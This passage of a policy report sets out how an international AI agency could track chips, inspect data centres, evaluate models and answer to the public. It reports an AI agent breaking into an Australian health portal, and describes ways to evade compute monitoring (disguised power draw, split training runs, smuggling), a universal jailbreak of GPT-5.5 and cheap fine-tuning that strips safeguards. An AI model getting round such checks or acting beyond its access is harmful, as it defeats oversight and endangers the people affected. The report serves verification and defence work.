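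Epoch AI's search for data centres gives some idea of what outsiders can achieve. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, its researchers located facilities with about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They looked only for large sites, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes them as saying that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. TechSpot reported that their power estimates can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the cooling fans run. The researchers also couldn't work out who was using the chips from power estimates alone, however accurate.

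They did much better with ownership records, tracing 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. About 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a hidden data centre would go undetected. The treaty's drafters think governments could locate large sites within days or weeks, but they mean ordinary ones. Other estimates cover how many chips could be found. *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to track all AI chips together, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The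 remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips. If each matched an H100 and they were all in one place, they could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in just over three months.

A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection. The scenario is set a few years ahead, when there will be many more chips. Still, this estimate suggests that the office should be careful about claiming to have found everything.

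The office would therefore need sources besides imagery. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends collecting records from the companies that supply data centres, since data centres contain many specialised components besides chips. A ministry hiding 50,000 chips would also have to buy chillers and transformers and hire people to install them, and any of those suppliers or technicians might disclose the project. The office could pass a suspicious order to the inspectorate, which could then ask for a visit.

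At a site it already knows about, the office needs to find out what the chips are doing. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, so the building's power draw tends to rise and fall in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether someone with only a power meter could detect this rhythm when the operator tried to disguise it. The test examined short stretches of readings and raised a false alarm in 1% of them. It detected some disguised runs almost every time and others in 8% to 20% of stretches, which is enough to catch a run that lasts for weeks. With a better disguise, however, it detected 15 of 200 runs in at most 2% of stretches. A power meter is useful, but the absence of alarms is weak evidence that no training took place if the operator has a motive to cheat.

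### Which hardware checks are ready

Many proposals assume that chips will one day do much of this checking. Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms and related controls by how close they are to working, and those ready now are mostly administrative: cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, analysis of trade data, export controls and physical inspection. Software that distinguishes training from other work has reached 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it.

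In a location check, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 km away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A few dozen servers could cover the world, possibly for under $1 million over several years. The method wouldn't find a chip that its owner had switched off or disconnected, and it fails if someone extracts the secret key. Even so, it seems the best value on Ansari's list, because the office would know which chip to ask about when one stopped replying.

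On-chip metering would count the operations a chip performs, so the office could add up the size of a training run directly. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. A secure version might put a separate processor in a sealed case and wipe its secrets if someone opens the case. Nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have the technology.

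Proof of training is at a similar stage. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and keep a record of the data it used. A verifier could then repeat a few short segments of the training and check whether they led from one copy to the next. This takes much less compute than repeating the whole run, and it would show whether a declared run was the one that took place. It wouldn't reveal an undeclared run on other chips. The verifier also needs to run the segments on a computer that both sides trust, and researchers haven't yet worked out a version that is both secure and efficient.

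So the mechanisms that a treaty between rivals needs most are the least ready. The UN's scientific advisers report that some experts think hardware that could verify states' claims would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, while others think it will never be ready. The treaty's drafters expect research and development to take two to five years. They think engineers could then retrofit existing chips in another year or two, if governments were already tracking them. In the meantime, the UN's advisers suggest starting with self-reporting and digital audit trails. They also describe add-on meters that measure power and network traffic from outside the chip, although these can't show what a chip is calculating.

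Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof. A government with a good laboratory can open up a chip and alter it, but doing that to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive and leave visible damage. The greater danger is a flaw that a government inserts at the factory, since every chip in the production run would have it. Members would want their own engineers to examine the design before relying on it.

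### Ways to get round the count

The ledger depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of chips in one place. Algorithmic progress slowly weakens that assumption, because developers need less compute each year to get the same ability. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^26 in a little over three years, and a hidden 10 MW site could then train it. The office would still see the leading runs, which are likely to keep growing, and it could lower its reporting limit as the standards division's tests showed smaller models catching up. Eventually the limit would cover universities and ordinary companies, and monitoring them would cost far more and annoy many more people.

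Developers can also spread training over many sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, and it's unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training. The sites training one of them exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, so there was little network traffic to notice. A customer could also split a run between cloud providers. In theory, someone could have divided the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, into 58 pieces of 10^22 FLOP, each too small to attract attention.

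If a developer split a training run across several sites, the office would still have the chips on its ledger. If cloud providers reported large customers to a single office, it could also add up each customer's use across providers, which no provider can do alone. To stay below a cluster limit of 16 H100s, the 10^26 run would need about 1,800 sites, and everyone running them would have to keep it secret. At this agency's limit of 1,000, though, 29 sites would be enough. This weakness is a good reason to count clusters together when they work on the same model.

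A third gap is compute that a model uses after training. Letting a model reason for longer, or try many answers and choose the best, can make it more capable without adding to its training total, so a limit on training runs doesn't cover this use. The ledger covers it partly, because running a model also takes chips, and the number of chips limits how many copies can work at once. The office could see that a company had 200,000 chips running a model, but it would need the company's records to know whether the chips were being used to serve customers or to do AI research.

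By December 2025, Gomes recounts, the US Justice Department had broken up a smuggling network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. At the treaty draft's price of roughly $31,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or a sixth of what the 10^26 run needs. A ledger would show the chips as a transfer that nobody received, and a location check might show roughly where they went, though the office might not get them back.

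Chips sold before the treaty are harder to track because nobody recorded them in a common register at the factory. Old sales records would locate many, and amnesties for late declarations might bring in others. These chips will also matter less over time, because they wear out and newer ones are much faster. There are far too many consumer graphics cards to register, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. The office could watch for unusually large orders of these cards, but it could probably do little else.

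Open-weight models are the biggest gap in compute tracking. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and train the model further, often with less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to weaken them. That experiment used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so closed models have the same problem if their developers let customers retrain them. OpenAI can withdraw that service, but nobody can recall published weights.

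Gomes argues that restricting open models would push people towards unmonitored providers and smuggled chips, and would leave poorer countries dependent on foreign companies. He would rather build safeguards into the hardware. Hardware safeguards would help with new chips, but people can already run smaller models on home computers, which no register will cover.

The office would see the original training run if it was large enough to report. It should register the run even if the developer has no plans to release the model, because a company could use a large private model to teach a smaller one and publish only the smaller one. After publication, the office could not tell from the ledger who was using the weights or how. The office can help most by alerting the standards division while training is still under way, so that testers can examine the model before anyone decides to release it.

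## The technical inspectorate: checking declarations on site

The compute office's ledger consists entirely of reported figures, so it could balance and still be wrong about what a facility contains. The technical inspectorate would send people to check the facility itself. The standards division's tests also mean little if the model being tested isn't the one the developer declared, so inspectors would visit laboratories to confirm that it is.

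### Three jobs

The inspectorate would need different people to check hardware, check how members used it, and evaluate models. Counting chips requires someone who can find one serial number in a hall of identical racks. Checking use requires an engineer who can read job logs and power records and tell whether they come from the same training run. Evaluating a model requires a tester who knows how to draw out its best performance.

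A clean result in one job is weak evidence about the others. A site might have every chip it declared and logs that match, yet still be training a model that can break into hospital networks. Keeping the teams separate also protects the host, because inspectors who count chips don't need to see training data.

Inspectors could start counting chips now, and several organisations already test frontier models. Checking how the chips are used is furthest behind, because the technical tools aren't ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), who doesn't claim to be an expert, surveys the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and writes that governments that agreed to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let them switch the data centres back on. A milder agreement, under which members only declare their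 training runs, could work with rougher checks.

### One inspection from notice to final report

The following routine inspection is hypothetical, and all the times are assumptions. The site is a data centre with 100,000 declared chips, where a company is training a model it has reported to the agency. Of the team's 20 members, twelve check the hardware, four check the records and four check the model.

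1. *Notice.* The agency names the site to the host government 48 hours before the team lands. From that moment the operator must preserve all its logs, including any that it would normally delete.
2. *Arrival.* Officials escort the team to the site. The operator updates its declaration with any chips that have come or gone since the last quarterly report, which gives it a fair chance to correct honest mistakes before anyone starts counting.
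3. *Identity and equipment checks.* The host compares each inspector with a list of people it accepted in advance. The team brings two identical sets of scanners and laptops. The host picks one set for the inspection and may take the other apart to look for hidden transmitters.
4. *Chips.* Inspectors draw serial numbers at random from the declaration and find those chips. They also pick racks at random and check that every chip in them is on the list. The first check finds missing chips, while the other finds chips that nobody declared.
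5. *Logs.* The records team checks whether the operator's job logs, power readings and network records fit the declared run.
6. *Model tests.* The evaluators record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any of the numbers change. They then repeat some of the standards division's tests on a machine in the building and compare the scores with those the company reported.
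7. *Interviews.* The team chooses engineers and technicians from a staff list and talks to them without managers present.
8. *Preliminary finding.* Before leaving, the team gives the host a written list of what matched, what didn't, and what the inspectors were unable to check.
9. *The host's reply.* The host has 14 days to explain any discrepancy and supply documents.
10. *Final report.* The team sends its report to the Director-General within 30 days, with the host's reply attached in full. The inspectors report facts, and the governing council decides whether they amount to a violation.

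Interviews can be more useful than they seem, because a technician may be able to tell inspectors in a minute what the records team would need a week to work out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts whistleblower protection among the main ways to verify AI development, because it lets employees confirm or contradict their employer's claims. Few people will speak frankly if they expect to lose their jobs, so members would need laws against retaliation before the first visit.

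The treaty should also limit how long a host can keep the team waiting. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host must give access inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours (four and a half days) of the team's arrival in the country, and the inspection can then last 84 hours. Servers will still be in place after such a delay, but digital records are easier to lose or delete, so the duty to preserve them should begin with the notice of inspection.

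### How many chips to check

Twelve people can't examine 100,000 chips in a few days, but they don't have to. If a share p of the declared chips is missing and the inspectors make n random checks, the chance that they find nothing wrong is about (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, that figure has to fall to 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3 ÷ p.

The table applies this to the site above. The last column assumes that the team works in six pairs, each taking three minutes per chip.

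| Share missing | Chips missing | Checks for a 95% chance | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | About 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | About 26,000 | 27 eight-hour days |
| One chip | 1 | 95,000 | 99 eight-hour days |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. If 1% of the chips are missing, about 300 checks are enough whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million, so large data centres take little work to inspect relative to their importance. Inspectors need more checks when a smaller share of the chips is missing. In the ledger example in the compute office's section, 400 of 135,000 chips were left unaccounted for. About 1,000 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those gaps, while 300 checks would have a 59% chance.

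Inspectors also have to sample the right unit. Many servers hold eight chips, so inspectors can read 304 serial numbers by opening 38 servers. If chips go missing a whole server at a time, though, those readings count as only 38 checks, and the chance of finding a 1% loss drops to about 32%.

If 1% of the chips were missing, inspectors who checked a sample of 300 would notice in about 95 of every 100 inspections. A clean sample doesn't mean there's a 95% chance that the operator is honest, because that probability also depends on what the agency knew beforehand. Repeat visits make small losses easier to detect. With 0.1% of the chips missing, one sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of finding the loss, but four independent samples over a year have a 70% chance.

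A sample of any size covers only the chips on the declared list. It can't reveal undeclared chips in a building across the road, or show what the listed chips were computing. Inspectors also have to know that each chip matches its label, which they could check by having some of the sampled chips run a standard calculation. One missing chip doesn't prove cheating, since it may be away for repair.

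### How much of a model to open up

Evaluators can work with anything from a customer's account to the model's weights.

| Access | What evaluators can conclude | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Outside queries, through the interface that customers use | The model can do at least what it did in the test. They learn much less about what it can't do. | Very little that a paying customer couldn't see |
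| Fine-tuning, meaning that evaluators train the model further on their own examples | Whether a dangerous ability remains when the model no longer refuses requests | Details of its abilities, and a riskier version of the model that someone has to guard |
| Internal records and staff | Whether the company's account of the model is sound, and how the model behaved during training and internal use | Research methods, plans and unreleased results |
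| Weights | Exactly which model they are testing, and something about what happens inside it | The product itself, since anyone with a copy can run it |

Evaluators who can only query a model from outside may find a flaw but be unable to confirm that it has been fixed. Britain's AI Security Institute spent six hours attacking the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting the model to comply with any harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only the company's word for it. An inspector would need the right to test the version that the company releases.

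Internal records can help inspectors find weaknesses in a company's risk assessment that they couldn't find by querying its models. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the company gave it internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. METR (2026) again had non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, and it judged that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its models were used, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk.

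Even someone who has a model's weights can't certify it as safe, because researchers can interpret only a small part of what goes on inside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* works with limits on training compute. It notes that an ideal agreement might instead rest on international approval of a developer's safety case (the full argument that a system is safe), but the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that.

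The agency's inspectors should probably be able to fine-tune models and see internal records normally, since the specimen standard already requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. They should handle weights only on the host's own machines, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive.

### Managed access and the secrecy problem

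The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present. It may also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them. In return, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' question in some other way, so that managed access does not become a way to refuse inspection.

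An AI laboratory could adopt nearly all of this. Staff could clear whiteboards, cover the screens of unrelated projects and show inspectors only the log entries for the declared run. Inspectors could also use confidential computing, which a chemical plant can't offer. A sealed part of a chip runs a program on data that the machine's owner can't read. The developer puts in its model, the inspectors put in their secret test, and only the score comes out. The privacy group OpenMined, the British institute and Anthropic have piloted the approach, and an article in Lawfare argues that companies and oversight bodies could use it at scale today. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by amodo, makes a similar case for checking narrow claims while the weights and data stay hidden.

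Such tools work best when the evidence an evaluator needs is separate from the secrets a company wants to protect, but in AI the two often overlap. A model's design may be a company's most valuable secret, and an evaluator may also need to understand it to judge whether the company could detect a model that was hiding its reasoning.

Arms control negotiators have disagreed before over how many on-site inspections are enough. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* attributes both numbers to political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than to seismic expertise, because inspections offered both reassurance and a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests,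 the only kind that needed inspectors.

The article argues that the problem reinforces itself in AI. Each extra measure of assurance may expose something valuable, and each attempt to limit that exposure leaves some doubt that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. Better analysis doesn't solve this, because software that finds more violations in the same data will also find more secrets. For example, power readings that confirm a training run might also let a rival work out how efficiently the company trains its models.

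The agency can reduce the problem by having the records team study the power readings on site and report only whether they fit the declaration. Member governments would never see the readings, but they would have to trust the inspectors. The standards division has the same difficulty with classified results.

### What the IAEA's tools offer

The IAEA combines what states report, what its own staff collect, including on visits, and outside sources such as satellite images and the press. About once a year it draws a conclusion about each state. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed 24 of the tools behind these conclusions and looked for an AI counterpart to each, considering how technically difficult it would be, which institutions and political backers it would need, and how soon it could start. She discusses three of the tools in detail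 and takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

The most feasible tool is the Open Source Information System, a database of news reports, company announcements, journal articles and social media posts about nuclear activity. It collects new items twice a day and tags each by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Analysts assigned to certain countries then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the items. A version for AI could cover model releases, patents and chip shipments. Krawec rates it highly because a few researchers with funding could build it without permission from any government or company. Before a visit, an inspector could use it to check whether a company's public claims match its confidential declaration.

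The Voluntary Reporting Scheme gets a middling rating. Under it, states tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as shipping routes or deals below the reporting threshold, and may report monthly or quarterly instead of yearly. The closest thing in AI is the system card, which developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Krawec would like developers to add incident reports, results from attempts to break their models, and summaries of the compute they used. The scheme depends on goodwill, though she thinks the threat of legislation might produce some. An inspectorate could use such reports as leads, but companies would choose what to leave out of them.

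Krawec gives her lowest rating to the Physical Inventory Listing. A nuclear facility lists all its material by type, quantity, form and location, and the IAEA compares the list with what inspectors measure. For AI, data centres would confidentially submit lists of their chips, processors, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems. The idea scores badly only because no existing agency could require the lists. Once one could, this would probably be the easiest of the three to enforce, and it would give inspectors more to compare than the chip ledger alone. For example, they could question a data centre that declared 100,000 chips but had cooling for 150,000.

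Many researchers think the comparison with nuclear inspection is a mistake. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and collected the usual objections. These are that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike nuclear weapons, which are narrow; that it is digital and hard to detect; that private companies lead its development; that experts disagree about its risks; and that it changes quickly and unpredictably.

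For an inspector, the most important objection to modelling the agency on the IAEA is that AI training is harder to detect than nuclear work. IAEA inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find particles of enriched uranium years after the work has stopped, but a training run leaves no such residue. The IAEA also uses a fixed threshold of 8 kg of plutonium, which it treats as roughly enough for a bomb. No number of chips can serve as a similar fixed threshold, because developers need less compute each year to get the same result. And once someone has copied a model's weights, an inspector can't learn anything about the copy by accounting for every chip at the original site.

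Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the history is still useful, since researchers also learn from nuclear policies that failed or wouldn't transfer. One of her examples is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An inspectorate with mostly American staff and equipment would invite the same reaction from China.

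Agreements without inspectors have a worse record. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements (2024)* recounts how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that only came to light through defectors.

### Powers that agencies rarely use

The IAEA's strongest inspection power is the special inspection, which it can demand when the information a state provides isn't enough. It appears to have used this power only twice. In 1992 Romania's new government invited the inspectors in, and they confirmed that the previous regime had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. In 1993 the agency asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, which refused and then announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The OPCW still seems never to have carried out a challenge inspection.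 Both bodies carry out routine inspections constantly, and the IAEA makes about 3,000 visits a year.

The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter some violations, so the power may be useful even though no government has ever used it. But governments have strong reasons not to request one, whatever the voting rule. The request is a public accusation, it may reveal what the accuser's spies know, and an inspection that finds nothing is embarrassing. After the poisonings in Salisbury in 2018, Britain instead invited OPCW experts to take samples on its own territory.

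An AI agency should therefore do as much as possible through visits that don't imply an accusation. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which most states have accepted, lets inspectors visit a wider range of places, usually on 24 hours' notice, to resolve an inconsistency. The AI agency could go a little further and choose some of these visits by lottery. If inspectors might visit any declared data centre in any given week, an operator couldn't take a visit as an insult, and inspectors could follow up a real suspicion without making it public. They would still need challenge inspections for suspected undeclared sites.

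### Who looks inside AI companies now

Governments' access to frontier models depends largely on goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute works under voluntary agreements, and on 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, though his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

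Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute would again be able to test models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* credits lobbying by Narayan and a summit with King Charles. Testing of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was already under way. Narayan didn't claim that the arrangement would last, and said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Britain is a close ally with a respected institute, yet it needed weeks of diplomacy to regain access it had lost because of one request from Washington. Most countries would have no chance of doing the same without a treaty.

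China's private institutes, which have no right of access to models, have less to lose. But Delo reports that Beijing has sent officials from two agencies into laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models.

One experiment in inspection is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites unnamed people who said both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't fairly describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval rights over the full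 text of reports.

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company computers, desks and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted text. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also describes two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish.

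On 16 November OpenAI signed up four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised. The rule on interviews looks like the worst of these terms, because employees are most useful to an evaluator when they contradict the company.

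Companies also choose their own evaluators. The first one Anthropic named was Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory with which they have significant other business.

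The White House accord adds outside auditors, due by 31 December 2026, to check whether a company's controls and monitoring work as intended. At the 3 December meeting that set this deadline, the companies also said they would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA 2026). But the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or a testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), and Delo adds that it doesn't oblige companies to notify a regulator of anything. Scientists from 34 countries argued in October's open letter on containment that voluntary commitments of this kind aren't enough (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026)).

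An agency's inspectors would have a right of entry and a salary that doesn't come from the company, both of which these arrangements lack. But people who spend four months in a laboratory will understand far more than a team that visits for four days. The agency could have both independence and that depth of understanding by posting resident inspectors to the handful of companies that train frontier models, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at every operating nuclear power plant. Resident inspectors can become too friendly with the company's staff, so they would need to rotate, perhaps every two years.

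### What the United States and China could try first

An inspectorate matters most between rivals, and researchers from both countries have started to work out what it could check. In a paper published on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues begin by turning governance goals into claims that someone can test. For example, the untestable goal "train AI responsibly" could become the claim "nobody used this site for a run above 10^26 FLOP in March."

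They describe three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. In this agency, oversight would mostly mean inspectors with access to sites, records and staff. Proof would include technical evidence that a declared training run produced a particular model, and infrastructure would include checks built into chips and data centres. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. If the agency opened soon, it could rely heavily only on oversight.

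They also call for research on verification methods that both countries can trust. If American engineers design a scanner alone, Chinese officials will wonder what else it records, and American officials will wonder the same about a Chinese scanner. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) thinks research done now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to each side's security. He is much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where the political obstacles are severe.

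*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points to a Cold War precedent for doing this research jointly. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, so both governments could judge the methods before relying on them. Two years later, the countries brought into force a treaty limiting underground tests, which they had signed in 1974 but had not ratified because they could not agree on verification.

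The United States and China could do the same with data centres long before either accepted a treaty. Each would invite a team from the other to count chips, compare logs with a practice declaration and test a harmless model. Both would then publish what went wrong. They could use sites that are about to close, where the chips are old and the secrets are worth little.

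## The public accountability arm: publication, complaints and outside review

Inspectors would report to the Director-General and the governing council, so governments would see every finding first and could keep it from everyone else. The public accountability arm would limit their power to do so.

### To whom the agency answers

Member states pay for the agency and can change its treaty, so on most questions it answers to them. The companies it inspects need protection from leaks and careless accusations. Everyone else bears the risk if the agency misses something, but has no formal say in what it does.

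Answering only to governments would not be enough, because they do not always want the public to know what has gone wrong. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health portal in June 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but has not published the full report. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He may be right, but nobody outside government can check. Governments on the council would be similarly tempted to withhold information, and they could agree to keep quiet about one another's companies.

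People harmed by the agency would also struggle to sue it, because international organisations usually have immunity in national courts. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died in the epidemic. In August 2016 an American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity, in the same week that the UN acknowledged it had played a role in the outbreak. A company whose secrets leaked from the agency could be equally unable to sue, so the treaty should create a body to hear such claims.

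Even when governments meet in public, they choose who speaks. An opinion article in IPS Journal complains that, apart from member states' representatives, nobody from civil society or the Global South spoke at the Security Council's AI meeting in September 2026.

### Does legitimacy require public participation?

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, have written much of the theory on this question. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they argue that people who judge AI governance only by its results risk overlooking procedure. On this view, a good safety record wouldn't by itself give the agency a right to decide for everyone.

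Erman and Furendal (2025), in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, write that because AI affects everyone, its development should arguably be under democratic control. Who should have a say, and how, depends on why we value democracy. Published findings and a good complaints body might satisfy someone who values it because it protects people's interests, but someone who thinks people have a right to share in decisions that bind them would want votes, or at least representatives with votes. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that democratic procedures will probably look different at the global level than within a country, and counts accountability and responsiveness among the outcomes that matter.

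Companies can't fill the gap by being open. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal accept that companies may strengthen transparency and accountability, but say that they lack the right kind of authority to make global governance democratic. The agency also can't avoid the problem by calling its work technical, because technical standards turn broad values into enforceable rules, as *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* points out.

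Himmelreich, the main sceptic, raises five objections to wider participation in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, including that it duplicates existing governance structures and that it takes so many resources that it leads to injustices of its own. *Democratising AI* (2023) is more sympathetic, but concedes that large-scale participation can be cumbersome and costly, and that volunteers have only a weak claim to speak for everyone else.

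Some of the best evidence that participation brings delay without control comes from advocates of more democracy. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds that institutions have become very good at documenting what communities tell them without letting it constrain their decisions. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) similarly criticizes projects that ask people to help design an AI system but never ask whether it should be built.

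Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight common objections to democratic control rest on misconceptions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) addresses the worry that the public can't understand AI. It agrees that non-experts shouldn't make technical decisions, but argues that many decisions about AI depend on values and that citizens' assemblies have handled similarly complex problems with help from experts.

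The sceptics are right about routine work. A 20-week procedure for adopting standards has room for one round of public comments, but not for a citizens' assembly on every threshold. The sceptics' argument is much weaker against a few rights that the agency can't ignore, such as a right to force an investigation or to get a written answer by a fixed date. These take little time and give outsiders some control.

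### The instruments and what they can compel

The arm could borrow from several working institutions, but most of them have less power than their names suggest.

| Instrument | Precedent | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings | OECD Working Group on Bribery | Publication, even if the country under review objects |
| Incident registry | US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Nothing; reports are voluntary |
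| Complaints about the organisation | World Bank Inspection Panel | A response from management to the bank's board |
| Complaints about a state | Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee | An explanation from the state |
| Seats for non-state parties | International Labour Organization (ILO) | A share of the votes on treaties and the budget |
| Parliamentary assembly | Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe | A reply from ministers; it also elects judges |
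| Citizens' assembly | Global Assembly of 2021 | Nothing |
| Whistleblower channel | US Securities and Exchange Commission | A reward, if the tip leads to a large enough penalty |
| Independent evaluation office | IMF Independent Evaluation Office | Access to staff and most documents |

The OECD's bribery group reviews how well each member enforces the ban on bribing foreign officials. IPS Journal recommends the group's "consensus minus one" rule, which stops a country from blocking its own assessment. The reports can embarrass governments, though some have ignored the same criticism for years. The agency should adopt the rule, but several allies could still combine to block a report, so it should also publish its findings automatically unless the council votes to delay them.

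The agency's AI incident registry should make reporting compulsory but copy the protection that NASA's aviation system gives people who report promptly. Pilots and air traffic controllers have sent that system more than two million reports since 1976. Their reports go to NASA rather than straight to the regulator, and someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually escape a penalty. AI has several incident databases, but they depend largely on the press. In October's open letter, scientists called for a mandatory record of containment failures, and IPS Journal calls for mandatory risk registries. OpenAI currently lets organisations affected by its models decide whether to be named. That's reasonable for a private company, but a government department shouldn't be able to keep its name out of the registry indefinitely.

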